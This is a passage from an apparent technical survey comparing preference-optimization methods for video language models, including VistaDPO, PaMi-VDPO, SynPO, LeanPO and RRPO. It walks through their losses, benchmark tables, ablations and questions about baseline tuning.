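ChatGPT's role as judge makes the question-answering gains harder to read. VistaDPO leads LLaVA-Hound-DPO by 8 points on the three tests that Zhang and colleagues used, but they had found that changing the ChatGPT version could move a model's average by 12. If the two rows come from different versions, the lead could be too large or too small. VistaDPO-7k also draws on the validation sets of MSVD, MSR-VTT and ActivityNet-QA, which gives its models practice with similar material. TGIF-QA isn't among the sources, and VistaDPO leads there by 12.7 points on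 Video-LLaVA and 4.4 on PLLaVA, so familiarity can't explain everything. (The dataset also includes material from Video-MME and TempCompass, so neither is a fair test of models trained on it.)

VistaDPO's gains were much smaller on MVBench, a multiple-choice test of 20 temporal skills that needs no AI judge. Video-LLaVA's score rose from 43.0% to 46.3% and PLLaVA's from 46.6% to 49.3%. Each model gained 1.5 points on the questions about action sequences.

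### What each level adds

The ablation is more informative than the main comparison because every run except the LLaVA-Hound one starts from Video-LLaVA and uses VistaDPO-7k. The rows below add one term at a time.

| Training of Video-LLaVA | VideoHallucer: both correct (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | |
| Ordinary DPO | 38.1 | +20.3 |
| DPO with two rejected responses | 39.8 | +1.7 |
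| plus whole-video term | 46.6 | +6.8 |
| plus time-span term | 49.4 | +2.8 |
| plus token term | 52.8 | +3.4 |
| plus object term (full VistaDPO) | 54.3 | +1.5 |

More than half of the gain comes from ordinary DPO on the new pairs. Without an SFT run on the chosen answers, there is no way to tell how much of that share depends on the rejected ones. The three altered inputs together add 11.1 points, a substantial effect for input-side contrast.

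Most of this gain comes from the whole-video term, which needs no annotation because it uses whatever other video is in the batch. The timestamps and boxes took far more work and together add 4.3 points. These figures also depend on the order in which the terms are added. Removing only the time-span term from the full loss lowers the score by 1.3 points, not 2.8. The token term, which alters no video, seems to matter at least as much as either of the annotated levels.

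The paper also compares different kinds of altered video. According to its text, a reversed video at the whole-video level gave 67.2% accuracy and an unrelated video gave 54.3%. But these are also the final model's scores on EventHallusion and VideoHallucer, so the comparison may be between two benchmarks rather than two alterations.

Another test measured how much the model's log-likelihoods shifted when frames or objects were masked. A larger shift means the output depends more on the video. The average shift was 1.86 for Video-LLaVA, 1.26 for the LLaVA-Hound version and 3.85 for VistaDPO. VistaDPO was trained on masked objects, so a large shift is partly expected, but the shift was still 2.42 without the object term.

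### When the altered video still supports the answer

In *PaMi-VDPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first tried a simpler method and found that it did harm. They trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B with the input-side term alone, using 10,000 videos with correct answers from existing SFT data and altering each video during training. The loss contained no rejected responses and no anchored term to keep the correct answer likely.

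Randomly chosen alterations reduced hallucination but lowered the average on three general benchmarks (NExT-QA, Video-MME and TempCompass) by 1.1 points. SFT on the same data raised that average by 1.0. Ding and colleagues then tried one alteration at a time. Their chart gives these changes, in points, relative to the untrained model:

| Rejected video | VideoHallucer | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
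| Another clip from the same long video | +3.5 | −1.1 |
| Cropped frames | +2.4 | −0.1 |
| Shuffled frames | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| Reversed frames | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Different frame rate | +0.7 | −0.2 |

Using an unrelated video, or combining two alterations, raised the VideoHallucer score by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. The model could tell these videos from the originals so easily that the loss fell quickly and the model learned little. It learned more from alterations that left the video more similar to the original, but all of these lowered its general scores, and the loss fell slowly and varied a lot.

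Ding and colleagues blame what they call false rejection. Suppose a video shows a red car pulling out of a garage, and a program reverses it. For the question "does the car enter or leave the garage?", the reversed video supports the opposite answer, so it makes a good rejected input. For "what colour is the car?", the answer is still red, but the loss trains the model to make "red" less likely given the reversed video.

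In such a pair, the correct answer has about the same log-ratio for both videos, and the loss stays near $\log 2\approx0.69$. The model can lower the loss only by letting the direction of playback affect its answer about colour, or by becoming less likely to report what the video shows. The VideoHallucer scores fit the second possibility. With randomly chosen alterations, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 75.5% on questions about things that were present, while it rose from 60.8% to 67.9% on questions about things that were absent.

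To test this explanation, Ding and colleagues had GPT-4o pick 3,000 questions that depend on time, for which shuffled frames should usually be a true rejection. They trained one model on these and another on 3,000 random questions, shuffling the frames for both. The general score fell by 0.4 points with the random questions. With the time-dependent questions, it rose slightly and the loss was steadier.

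This supports the explanation, but the two sets differ in more than the number of false rejections. One of the general benchmarks, TempCompass, tests temporal understanding, so training on temporal questions might have helped anyway. SFT on each set would have shown how much that training helped.

### Weighting the alterations by the prompt

PaMi-VDPO deals with false rejection by giving the model several altered versions of each video and weighting them according to the question. The standard version uses two:

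1. A program makes one version with shuffled frames and takes another clip from the same long video. If no other clip is available, it crops the frames instead.
2. The model processes the question and answer with the original video, $m_w$, and with each altered one, $m_i$.
3. The program measures how much each alteration changes the model's output probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence $d_i$. This is 0 for identical distributions and at most $\log 2$.
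4. The alteration that changes the output more gets the larger weight in the loss.

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(d_i)}{\sum_j\exp(d_j)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho(y\mid m_w,q)-\sum_i\alpha_i\,\rho(y\mid m_i,q)\big]\Big)$$

For the question about the car's colour, shuffling the frames should change almost nothing, so the divergence might be 0.02. For a clip without the car, it might be 0.5. The weights are then 0.38 and 0.62, so the model learns more from the clip that lacks the evidence.

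But the false rejection still has well over a third of the weight, and the formula can't reduce it much further. The divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, so the larger of two weights can't exceed two thirds unless the code sums the divergence over many tokens or rescales it. The paper's diagram shows weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which the formula can't produce from a single pair of distributions.

The weights also depend on what the model is already sensitive to. If it is insensitive to frame order, shuffling won't change its output even when the question is about order. The shuffled video then gets the smaller weight in the cases where the model most needs it. Using GPT-4o to sort the questions would avoid this, but Ding and colleagues wanted to save that cost.

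### Results against SFT and ordinary DPO

Ding and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B with each method on the same 10,000 examples. The EventHallusion column averages its yes-or-no questions and its descriptions.

| Accuracy (%), Ding and colleagues | VideoHallucer: present | VideoHallucer: absent | VideoHallucer: both | EventHallusion | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.1 | 60.8 | 48.5 | 47.3 | 67.0 |
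| SFT | 85.1 | 61.1 | 50.1 | 48.4 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary DPO | 81.9 | 66.2 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 67.6 |
| One altered video | 75.5 | 67.9 | 51.1 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| PaMi-VDPO | 82.8 | 69.9 | 53.8 | 53.2 | 68.2 |

The SFT run is the control that VistaDPO lacks. It starts from the same model and trains on the same videos and correct answers, so the difference of 3.7 points on VideoHallucer and 4.8 on EventHallusion measures the benefit of the altered videos. On the general benchmarks, SFT accounts for nearly all of the gain. PaMi-VDPO does use more computation, because it processes three videos per example and SFT processes one.

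The comparison with DPO is less exact. For DPO, the model generated several answers from altered videos, and GPT-4o decided which were better, so the chosen answers were probably not the ones PaMi-VDPO used.

A further experiment uses LLaVA-Hound's 17,000 pairs to compare the methods on more closely matched data. PaMi-VDPO beat DPO by 1.3 points on VideoHallucer and about half a point on EventHallusion, but was 0.1 points worse on the general benchmarks, so input-side contrast had little advantage on those pairs. On LongVA-7B, PaMi-VDPO's lead was larger, at 2.8 points on VideoHallucer and 3.5 on EventHallusion.

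The ablations suggest that the weights matter less than having two different alterations. These are the gains over the untrained model, in points:

| Rejected videos | VideoHallucer | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One altered video | +2.6 | −1.1 |
| Two, equal weights | +4.6 | +0.4 |
| Two, more weight on the one that changes the output less | +3.8 | −0.7 |
| Two, more weight on the one that changes it more (PaMi-VDPO) | +5.3 | +1.2 |

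Using two alterations instead of one turns the loss on the general benchmarks into a small gain. The prompt-dependent weights then add 0.7 and 0.8 points. Reversing the weights makes both scores worse, as the theory of false rejection predicts. However, the paper gives only one score per setting, and differences this small need repeated runs to confirm.

### What is specific to video

False rejection can also happen with images, because a crop can leave the evidence intact. But only video can be altered by reordering frames without changing the frames themselves. Reversal and shuffling are useful for questions about order and direction, but mostly counterproductive for questions about colour, number or place.

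Video frames also repeat much of the same content. Masking an object in a photograph removes it, but an object masked in one frame of a video may still be visible in dozens of others. VistaDPO avoids this problem at the object level by using a single frame. Another clip from the same video usually shows the same people and rooms. This can make it the best choice of rejected input, because it is hard to recognise as wrong, or the worst, because for many questions it isn't wrong.

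Sampling can cause the opposite error. Ding and colleagues trained with only 8 frames per video, which can miss a quick movement. Reversing the video would then change the correct answer to a question about that movement, but the sampled frames would contain no evidence for either answer.

Unrelated videos added 6.8 points in VistaDPO's ablation but only 0.2 or 0.3 in PaMi-VDPO's. The starting models may explain the difference. VistaDPO's Video-LLaVA got only 17.8% of the VideoHallucer pairs right, so even an easy contrast could teach it to use the video, while PaMi-VDPO's LLaVA-OneVision began at 48.5%. VistaDPO also combined the unrelated videos with ordinary DPO. After training, the two models scored about the same, at 54.3% and 53.8%. Their EventHallusion scores aren't comparable because the papers report different results for Video-LLaVA before preference training (45.9% and 50.6% on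 the yes-or-no questions).

Later work has not settled on one way to choose the altered video. *Investigating and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Temporal Inconsistency* (2025) adds shuffled, cropped and partly blank videos to LLaVA-Hound's pairs. LLaVA-Hound's questions cover all kinds of content, so the same risk of false rejection applies. The paper also adds a third kind of contrast, in which GPT-4o inserts a misleading statement into the question. Poppi and colleagues avoid most false rejections by generating a second video in which the answer is meant to change. Huang and colleagues, who built the VidPair-Halluc benchmark, also favour generated videos, because finding real pairs without irrelevant differences takes careful manual annotation.

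## Changing the loss: SynPO, LeanPO and RRPO on video models

VistaDPO and PaMi-VDPO add altered videos to the comparison. Other methods keep the usual pair of responses to the same video but change the loss. Most of these changes are meant to prevent likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely during training.

### IPO, KTO and SimPO

Several alternatives to DPO came from work on text models. With $\rho$ again standing for a response's log-ratio, Raheja and Pochhi define Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) by

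$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w\mid x)-\rho(y_l\mid x)]-1\big)^2$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always pushes the two responses further apart. IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises beyond it.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs no pairs, only responses with the label "good" or "bad". It raises the likelihood of the good ones and lowers that of the bad ones, as *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes. KTO measures each response against a shared baseline rather than against a partner:

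$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=-\lambda_w\,\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w\mid x)-z_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)-\lambda_l\,\sigma\big(z_{\mathrm{ref}}-\beta\rho(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

The baseline $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is $\beta$ times the average KL divergence between the model and the reference. The weights $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ set how much good and bad responses count.

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model:

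$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. According to *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), this amounts to DPO with a constant in place of the reference model, plus division by length and a target margin, $\gamma$. Dividing by length keeps a long response from counting for more just because it is long.

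IPO, SimPO and KTO don't prevent displacement. In the first section's example, training could leave a pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3, or of −4 and −9. At $\beta=0.1$, IPO's loss is 0.25 in both cases. SimPO's loss is also the same in both if the two responses are equally long. KTO's loss is lower in the first case, but only by 0.01 (with the baseline at 0 and both weights at 1).

DPO-Positive (DPOP) deals with displacement directly. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

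$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w\mid x)-\rho(y_l\mid x)-\lambda\max(0,-\rho(y_w\mid x))]\big)$$

With $\lambda=5$, the loss is 0.47 in the first case and 1.70 in the second. mDPO's anchored term has the same purpose. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) instead removes the reference model and adds an SFT term on the chosen response.

### Seven losses on detailed video captions

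Dang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SynPO*, compared DPO and these five alternatives with a loss of their own on video captioning. Their main base model was AuroraCap, which writes detailed captions. They made the preference pairs from more than 10,000 videos in an existing collection, ShareGPT4Video:

1. AuroraCap writes ten captions of each video. It drafts each caption and then revises it with the draft in its prompt.
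2. Qwen-Plus, working from text alone, scores the captions on three criteria: agreement with AuroraCap's captions of short clips from the same video (0–5), fluency and fit to the instruction (0–5), and agreement with the other nine captions (0–3).
3. The caption with the highest total becomes the chosen response, and the one with the lowest total becomes the rejected response.

This is cheap, but if AuroraCap makes the same mistake in most of its captions, the scores favour the mistake.

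Every run used LoRA, a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, for up to five passes over the data. Dang and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. They list these search ranges for the other settings:

- DPO, KTO and CPO: $\beta$ of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1.
- IPO: four targets for the gap between the log-ratios, from 0.5 to 50.
- DPOP: four values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5, and $\lambda$ of 5, 10, 25 or 50.
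- SimPO: $\beta$ of 2 or 2.5, and six values of $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 1.6.
- SynPO: three values for each of its two settings.

(Their list also prints KTO's second term with a plus sign, which would make bad responses likelier. This is probably a misprint.)

The first five columns of the table cover parts of VDC, the caption test that *AVC-DPO* also used, but they show a language model's grades instead of accuracy. For VDD, a language model grades how closely a caption matches a detailed reference. The last two columns are CIDEr scores, which measure overlap in wording with short human captions.

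| AuroraCap | Camera | Short caption | Background | Main object | Detailed caption | VDD | VATEX | MSR-VTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.22 | 1.79 | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 38.4 | 33.2 |
| SFT | 1.43 | 1.85 | 1.73 | 1.72 | 1.91 | 2.18 | 39.2 | 34.0 |
| DPO | 1.39 | 1.89 | 1.70 | 1.73 | 1.94 | 2.23 | 39.6 | 34.1 |
| CPO | 1.42 | 1.81 | 1.75 | 1.72 | 1.94 | 2.25 | 40.8 | 34.1 |
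| IPO | 1.44 | 1.83 | 1.74 | 1.76 | 1.95 | 2.21 | 39.8 | 34.3 |
| SimPO | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.76 | 1.75 | 1.96 | 2.26 | 40.2 | 34.5 |
| KTO | 1.53 | 1.88 | 1.73 | 1.78 | 1.97 | 2.27 | 40.1 | 34.3 |
| DPOP | 1.55 | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.96 | 2.30 | 41.1 | 34.8 |
| SynPO | 1.78 | 1.94 | 1.91 | 1.87 | 2.04 | 2.43 | 42.5 | 35.4 |

DPO barely improves on SFT. Both average 1.73 over the five parts of VDC, and DPO leads by 0.05 on VDD. If the SFT run used the chosen captions, as seems likely, adding the rejected captions with the standard DPO loss made almost no difference to the scores.

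The six existing losses have similar VDC averages, from 1.73 to 1.79. Each has only one score per test, so most of their ranking could be chance. DPOP's lead is more convincing because it beats the other five on the VDC average, VDD, VATEX and MSR-VTT. It is also the only one of the six with an explicit penalty for displacement. But it was tuned over 16 combinations of settings, compared with three for DPO.

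SynPO beats DPO by 0.18 on the VDC average, by 0.20 on VDD and by 2.9 points on VATEX. Nearly half of the VDC gain comes from descriptions of camera movement. Dang and colleagues repeated the comparison with DPO on pairs from two other video collections and on two other base models, LLaVA-1.6-7B-video and InternVL2-8B. SynPO led on the VDC average by 0.15 to 0.18 each time, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. They did not repeat the comparison with the other five losses on video.

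### SynPO's objective

Dang and colleagues argue that DPO turns a model that writes captions into one that ranks them. In their experiments, the gradient from rejected responses outgrew the gradient from chosen ones as training went on. In their plot of language ability, DPO passes SFT early in training and later falls below it.

The SynPO paper also calls DPO's derivation unsound, arguing that it treats the reward as fixed in one step and trainable in the next. This objection seems mistaken, so the case for SynPO rests on its experiments. The derivation gives a formula for the reward that corresponds to any given model, so training the model and fitting the reward are the same operation.

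SynPO uses two averages of the probabilities that the model gives to a caption's tokens. The geometric mean is $g(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, and $a(y)$ is the ordinary mean. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SynPO}}=-\sigma\big(\alpha\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]\big)-\lambda\,a(y_w)$$

with $\alpha$ between 20 and 50 and $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3. There is no reference model.

The first term ranks the captions. Because $g$ can't fall below zero, a model gains little by making an unlikely caption even less likely. Suppose an already unlikely rejected caption has 100 tokens and its geometric mean token probability drops from 0.02 to 0.01. DPO's margin grows by 6.9 at $\beta=0.1$, while the number inside $\sigma$ in SynPO grows by only 0.3 at $\alpha=30$.

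The ranking term also levels off quickly. At $\alpha=30$, a gap of 0.1 between the two means already gives $\sigma(3)\approx0.95$, and a wider gap adds little. The term is just as flat when the gap is large and negative, so pairs that the model ranks badly wrong produce little gradient in SynPO, whereas in DPO they produce the most. This should make SynPO less sensitive to wrong labels but worse at correcting the model's large errors.

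The second term is meant to preserve fluency. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, raising the last to 0.2 increases the geometric mean from 0.52 to 0.62, but the ordinary mean only from 0.70 to 0.725. Dang and colleagues had a language model rate the importance of each token and found that the important ones tend to have low probabilities. They therefore use the geometric mean to compare content and the ordinary mean to keep the easy grammatical words likely.

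SynPO keeps most of its gain over DPO without the fluency term, averaging 1.87 on VDC, compared with 1.91 for the full loss and 1.73 for DPO. Using the ordinary mean in both terms gives 1.89, so the choice of average also matters little. Removing the $\sigma$ function lowers the score to 1.78, which suggests that its levelling off is the most useful part of the design.

The captioning results also don't measure fluency or hallucination separately, and the published examples are mixed. SynPO's caption of a snowy street mentions a white van in the background, then two sentences later says there are no other vehicles in immediate view. For a video of a man dressed as Batman in a school cafeteria, the original AuroraCap quoted the on-screen text about a visit for cancer awareness, while the SynPO model left it out. Dang and colleagues prefer the SynPO caption in both cases, partly for its livelier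 wording.

Training with SynPO takes about 20% less time than with DPO, because no reference model has to process the captions. SimPO and CPO should save about as much. But as Dang and colleagues note in their appendix, one can compute the reference model's outputs once and reuse them, which would remove much of the difference over several passes through the data.

### LeanPO: likely answers as well as true ones

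*LeanPO* starts from the observation that displacement is worse in video models. Under DPO, the probabilities of both responses fell more steeply in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B than in Llama3-8B-Instruct, a text model. The paper attributes this to repetitive frames, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause. Training one video model with different numbers of frames would be a better test.

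LeanPO uses the same reward as SimPO, the average log-probability of the response under the model in training, multiplied by $\beta$. It also keeps SimPO's target margin $\gamma$. The paper shows that the chosen response's reward stays steady during LeanPO training but drops sharply under DPO. However, LeanPO's reward is an average over tokens, while DPO's is a sum. If each of 100 tokens loses 0.1 in log-probability, the sum falls by 10 and the average by 0.1, so LeanPO's curve would look flatter even if the chosen response lost the same log-probability under both methods. LeanPO's loss still depends only on the gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses.

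The remedy therefore has to come partly from the data. The paper found that reference answers, though correct, had the lowest average likelihood of all the responses it tested, because the model wouldn't phrase them that way. LeanPO instead has the model write the chosen response:

1. The model answers the question with the video and the reference answer as a hint.
2. It receives its first answer and the hint again, and writes an improved answer. This is the chosen response.
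3. It answers from an altered video without the hint. This is the rejected response.

The chosen response is then likely as well as mostly true, and training has less distance to cover.

LeanPO adds only a form of label smoothing to SimPO's loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the loss assigns to the chosen response winning. If the reward gap exceeds a threshold, LeanPO replaces $p$ with $(1-\alpha)p+\alpha(1-p)$. The paper presents this as protection against wrong labels, on the assumption that a label is probably wrong when the rejected response is more likely than the chosen one. As printed, however, the rule applies to pairs where the chosen response has a much higher reward, which are the least likely to be mislabelled. It therefore weakens the training signal from pairs that the model already ranks clearly. At $\alpha=0.5$ the expression becomes a constant and those pairs contribute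 no gradient, yet accuracy on Video-MME was 43.0%, only 0.6 points below the best setting.

The table compares the losses on LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. DREAM-1K tests detailed descriptions and is scored by F1. LeanPO's pairs come from the same videos and questions as LLaVA-Hound's.

| Loss | Pairs | Video-MME | LongVideoBench | MLVU | DREAM-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 38.8 | 40.1 | 43.4 | 23.3 |
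| SFT | reference answers only | 40.5 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 24.8 |
| DPO | LLaVA-Hound | 41.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 | 19.0 |
| SimPO | LLaVA-Hound | 39.6 | 40.9 | 45.0 | 26.1 |
| LeanPO | LLaVA-Hound | 41.5 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| DPO | LeanPO | 42.4 | 43.0 | 44.2 | 26.3 |
| SimPO | LeanPO | 42.6 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 26.1 |
| LeanPO | LeanPO | 43.6 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 26.5 |

When both methods train on LeanPO's pairs, LeanPO beats DPO by 1.2 points on Video-MME, by about one point on LongVideoBench and MLVU, and by 0.2 on DREAM-1K. On LLaVA-Hound's pairs, the new loss makes little difference, with a lead of 0.1 points on Video-MME. LeanPO's pairs also improve DPO's results, especially on DREAM-1K, where DPO training on LLaVA-Hound's pairs had lowered the score by more than four points.

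Even the 1.2 points may not come entirely from the loss. The SimPO run on LeanPO's pairs has exactly the same scores as an ablation run in the paper that skipped the second step, in which the model improves its answer. If they are the same run, SimPO was trained on weaker data than LeanPO. Adding the second step raised Video-MME from 42.6% to 43.2%, and label smoothing raised it to 43.6%. The paper doesn't make clear which version of the pairs was used for DPO.

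LeanPO improved the Video-MME score by 4.8 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives this as 12.4%, which is the improvement relative to the starting score. On LLaVA-Video, a stronger model, LeanPO added 0.5 points. It also improved two Qwen models more than DPO did, but in that comparison DPO used LLaVA-Hound's pairs and LeanPO used its own.

### RRPO: penalising only the wrong phrase

Sarkar and Etemad, who also ran the TPO tests described earlier, introduced Refined Regularized Preference Optimization (RRPO) in April 2025. They criticise DPO for penalising every token in the rejected response when only a few may be wrong.

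To make the pairs, a program masks a quarter to a half of each video frame, shuffles the frames, and asks the model a question about the result. A wrong answer becomes the rejected response, and the correct answer from an existing training set becomes the chosen one. GPT-4o-mini marks the phrases where the two differ. For long answers, it also rewrites the rejected response as a copy of the correct one with the errors inserted.

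Let $\rho_i$ be the log-ratio of the tokens in the $i$th marked phrase alone. RRPO's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_i\big[\rho_i^{w}-\rho_i^{l}\big]\Big)+\alpha\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{w,<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{w,<t})\big)$$

The first part is DPO restricted to the marked phrases. The second goes through the chosen response token by token and penalises any change in the model's prediction of the next one. (The paper's main equation gives this part the opposite sign, which would reward drift, but its pseudocode agrees with the formula here.)

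Suppose a video shows a woman opening a door. The chosen sentence is "The woman opens the door and walks out", and the rejected one replaces "opens" with "closes". Midway through training, the log-ratios might be as follows.

| | "The woman" | "opens" or "closes" | "the door and walks out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen sentence | 0 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Rejected sentence | 0 | −0.5 | −3.0 | −3.5 |
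| Gap that DPO counts | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Gap that RRPO counts | none | 1.0 | none | 1.0 |

The opening words always cancel, because both sentences begin the same way. The words after the verb, "the door and walks out", don't cancel, because the model predicts them from different beginnings. Two thirds of DPO's gap comes from these five words, even though they are correct in both sentences and the model has made them less likely in both. RRPO doesn't reward the model for that, and the second part of its loss penalises the model for making them less likely in the chosen sentence.

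RRPO needs a correct phrase to compare with each wrong one, so it cannot penalise an answer for leaving out an event. It also depends on GPT-4o-mini to find every error.

Sarkar and Etemad compared RRPO with DPO and three later losses on LongVU-7B. DDPO gives extra weight to the words that differ between the preferred and rejected responses, TDPO adds a token-by-token KL term, and DPA does both in another form.

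| LongVU-7B | Average change | VideoHallucer | TVBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 39.2 | 53.7 | 63.6 | 56.2 |
| DPO | +0.7 | 40.9 | 54.3 | 63.6 | 56.6 |
| DPA | +0.7 | 40.3 | 54.6 | 63.9 | 56.9 |
| TDPO | +0.8 | 41.4 | 53.9 | 63.8 | 57.0 |
| DDPO | +0.9 | 41.7 | 54.2 | 63.6 | 56.7 |
| RRPO without the KL part | +0.6 | 39.1 | 54.9 | 63.9 | 57.4 |
| RRPO on whole responses | +1.7 | 43.0 | 54.3 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
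| RRPO | +2.5 | 44.0 | 56.5 | 64.5 | 57.7 |

RRPO's distinctive idea is to penalise only the wrong phrases, but on its own this did no better than DPO. The KL term gave most of the improvement, and the phrase-level penalty helped only in combination with it. Sarkar and Etemad expected something like this, because without the KL term a model can get the reward by producing the right key phrase in a poor or incomplete answer.

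RRPO scored higher than DPO in 21 of 24 comparisons, across eight benchmarks and three base models, equalled it in two and lost one. Its average lead was 2.3 points on VideoChat2, 1.1 on LLaVA-Video and 1.5 on LongVU. The largest differences were on VideoHallucer, where VideoChat2 scored 32.9% with RRPO and 22.1% with DPO. On LLaVA-Video, part of the lead comes from DPO making the model worse. DPO lowered the model's Video-MME score from 64.0% to 63.1%, while RRPO raised it to 64.5%.

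The KL term also allowed faster training by keeping the trained model close to its base model. RRPO's learning rate was ten times higher than DPO's, yet the KL divergence from the base model was about 1 after RRPO, compared with about 20 after DPO.

There is no SFT run on the correct answers, but an experiment with different ways of generating the rejected answers shows that they matter. RRPO lowered VideoChat2's average on four benchmarks by 3.5 points when the wrong answers came from the unaltered video, and raised it by 4.1 points when they came from masked and shuffled video. This 7.6-point difference is far larger than the one between RRPO and DPO.

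The pairs may also favour RRPO. Rewriting makes the two long responses almost identical, and Razin and colleagues found that displacement is worst when the model represents the two responses similarly. RRPO's lead might therefore be smaller on pairs such as LLaVA-Hound's, where the whole answer differs.

### The same losses on image models

The closest image counterpart to Dang and colleagues' comparison is *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024). It trained InternVL2-8B with ten preference losses, including DPO and IPO, and tested the resulting models on M3CoT, a set of multiple-choice questions that require reasoning about images. All ten losses used the same learning rate and the settings recommended in their original papers.

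On both images and video, DPO does better with a term that keeps the chosen response likely. On images, adding an SFT term improved step-by-step reasoning with every loss. On video, DPOP did best among the existing losses, and most of RRPO's gain came from its KL term. CPO is an exception, because it has an SFT term but did only about as well as DPO on video. It also lacks a reference model, which may have cancelled the benefit.

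The value of a reference model is less consistent. On images, ORPO, which has none, did worse overall than the other losses with an SFT term, and the paper concludes that a frozen reference is crucial. On video captions, SimPO and SynPO, which also have no reference model, both beat DPO. In *LeanPO*, SimPO trained on LLaVA-Hound's pairs trailed DPO on Video-MME but led it by seven points on DREAM-1K. Direct comparisons on images don't clearly favour either loss. In *Structured and Abstractive Reasoning on Multi-modal Relational Knowledge Images* (2025), DPO and SimPO were within about three points of each other on every score for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and each was ahead on some.

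DPO's advantage over SFT also differs between the image and video studies. In the image study, almost all ten losses beat SFT on the chosen responses, while DPO and SFT were level on VDC. The task probably explains more of this difference than the medium does. A program can check multiple-choice answers, so the image pairs have reliable labels, and the training questions came from the same benchmark as the test. Dang and colleagues' labels depend on a text model's assessment of captions.

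The image study didn't test KTO, but it did test BCO, which like KTO treats each response separately. BCO with an SFT term was among the best for step-by-step reasoning. That fits KTO's slight lead over DPO on video, but not its results on text. In Dang and colleagues' text experiments, KTO and IPO both trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, with all four starting models. *PORT* (2024) also found DPO ahead on school mathematics problems, with a score of 58.9% against 56.4% for IPO and 54.6% for KTO.

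The DDPO loss came from work on correcting hallucinations in image models. When applied to the video model LongVU, it improved on DPO by 0.2 points.

The three new methods lack a matched comparison with images. Dang and colleagues tested SynPO on video and text, and Sarkar and Etemad tested RRPO only on video. *LeanPO* includes an image model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, but doesn't also train it with DPO on the same pairs. With LeanPO, that model improved on seven of nine benchmarks and got worse on the other two, which are the two parts of MME.

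None of the three papers compares its method with either of the other two. LLaVA-Video is the only base model that LeanPO and RRPO share, and their gains on it are almost the same. Both added 0.5 points on Video-MME. LeanPO added 0.7 points on MLVU and 0.4 on LongVideoBench, while RRPO added 0.5 and 0.3. The comparison is rough because the two groups measured quite different starting scores for the model.

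### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

Comparisons like these depend on the settings for each loss, and authors have more reason to tune their own method well. *Explicit Preference Optimization* notes that KTO and SimPO have extra settings that can be adjusted in their favour. When *PORT* tuned each loss separately and extensively, DPO performed best.

Dang and colleagues are the most open of the three groups because they publish their search ranges. But these allow nine combinations for SynPO and only three for DPO, and DPO's $\beta$ goes no higher than 0.1. Li and colleagues used 0.2 and 0.3 for TPO, and Poppi and colleagues used 0.7. A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model, so the range leaves out the values most likely to limit the drift that SynPO is meant to fix.

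The shared learning rate is also a problem. Dang and colleagues attribute DPO's success elsewhere to low learning rates, citing $10^{-6}$ in the original work, and say that its decline is worse at higher rates, but they trained DPO at five times the original rate. The effect of the higher rate may be small, because LoRA usually tolerates higher rates than full training and choosing the best checkpoint avoids the worst of a late decline.

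*LeanPO* gives no settings for its DPO and SimPO runs, and it reports choosing its own smoothing factor by score on Video-MME, the benchmark on which it claims its largest lead. Sarkar and Etemad list different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each base model under RRPO, but none for DPO. They also shuffled frames differently for different models, in each case using the method that gave RRPO the best average on four of the test benchmarks. DPO might have done better with another method.

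RRPO's lead over DPO is the hardest to attribute to tuning, because it appears on three quite different models and is large on VideoHallucer. SynPO's lead is equally consistent, but training DPO on the same captions with a $\beta$ of 0.3 or 0.5 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ would be an easy way to check whether tuning explains it.

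## An image method on audio: mDPO with distorted sound

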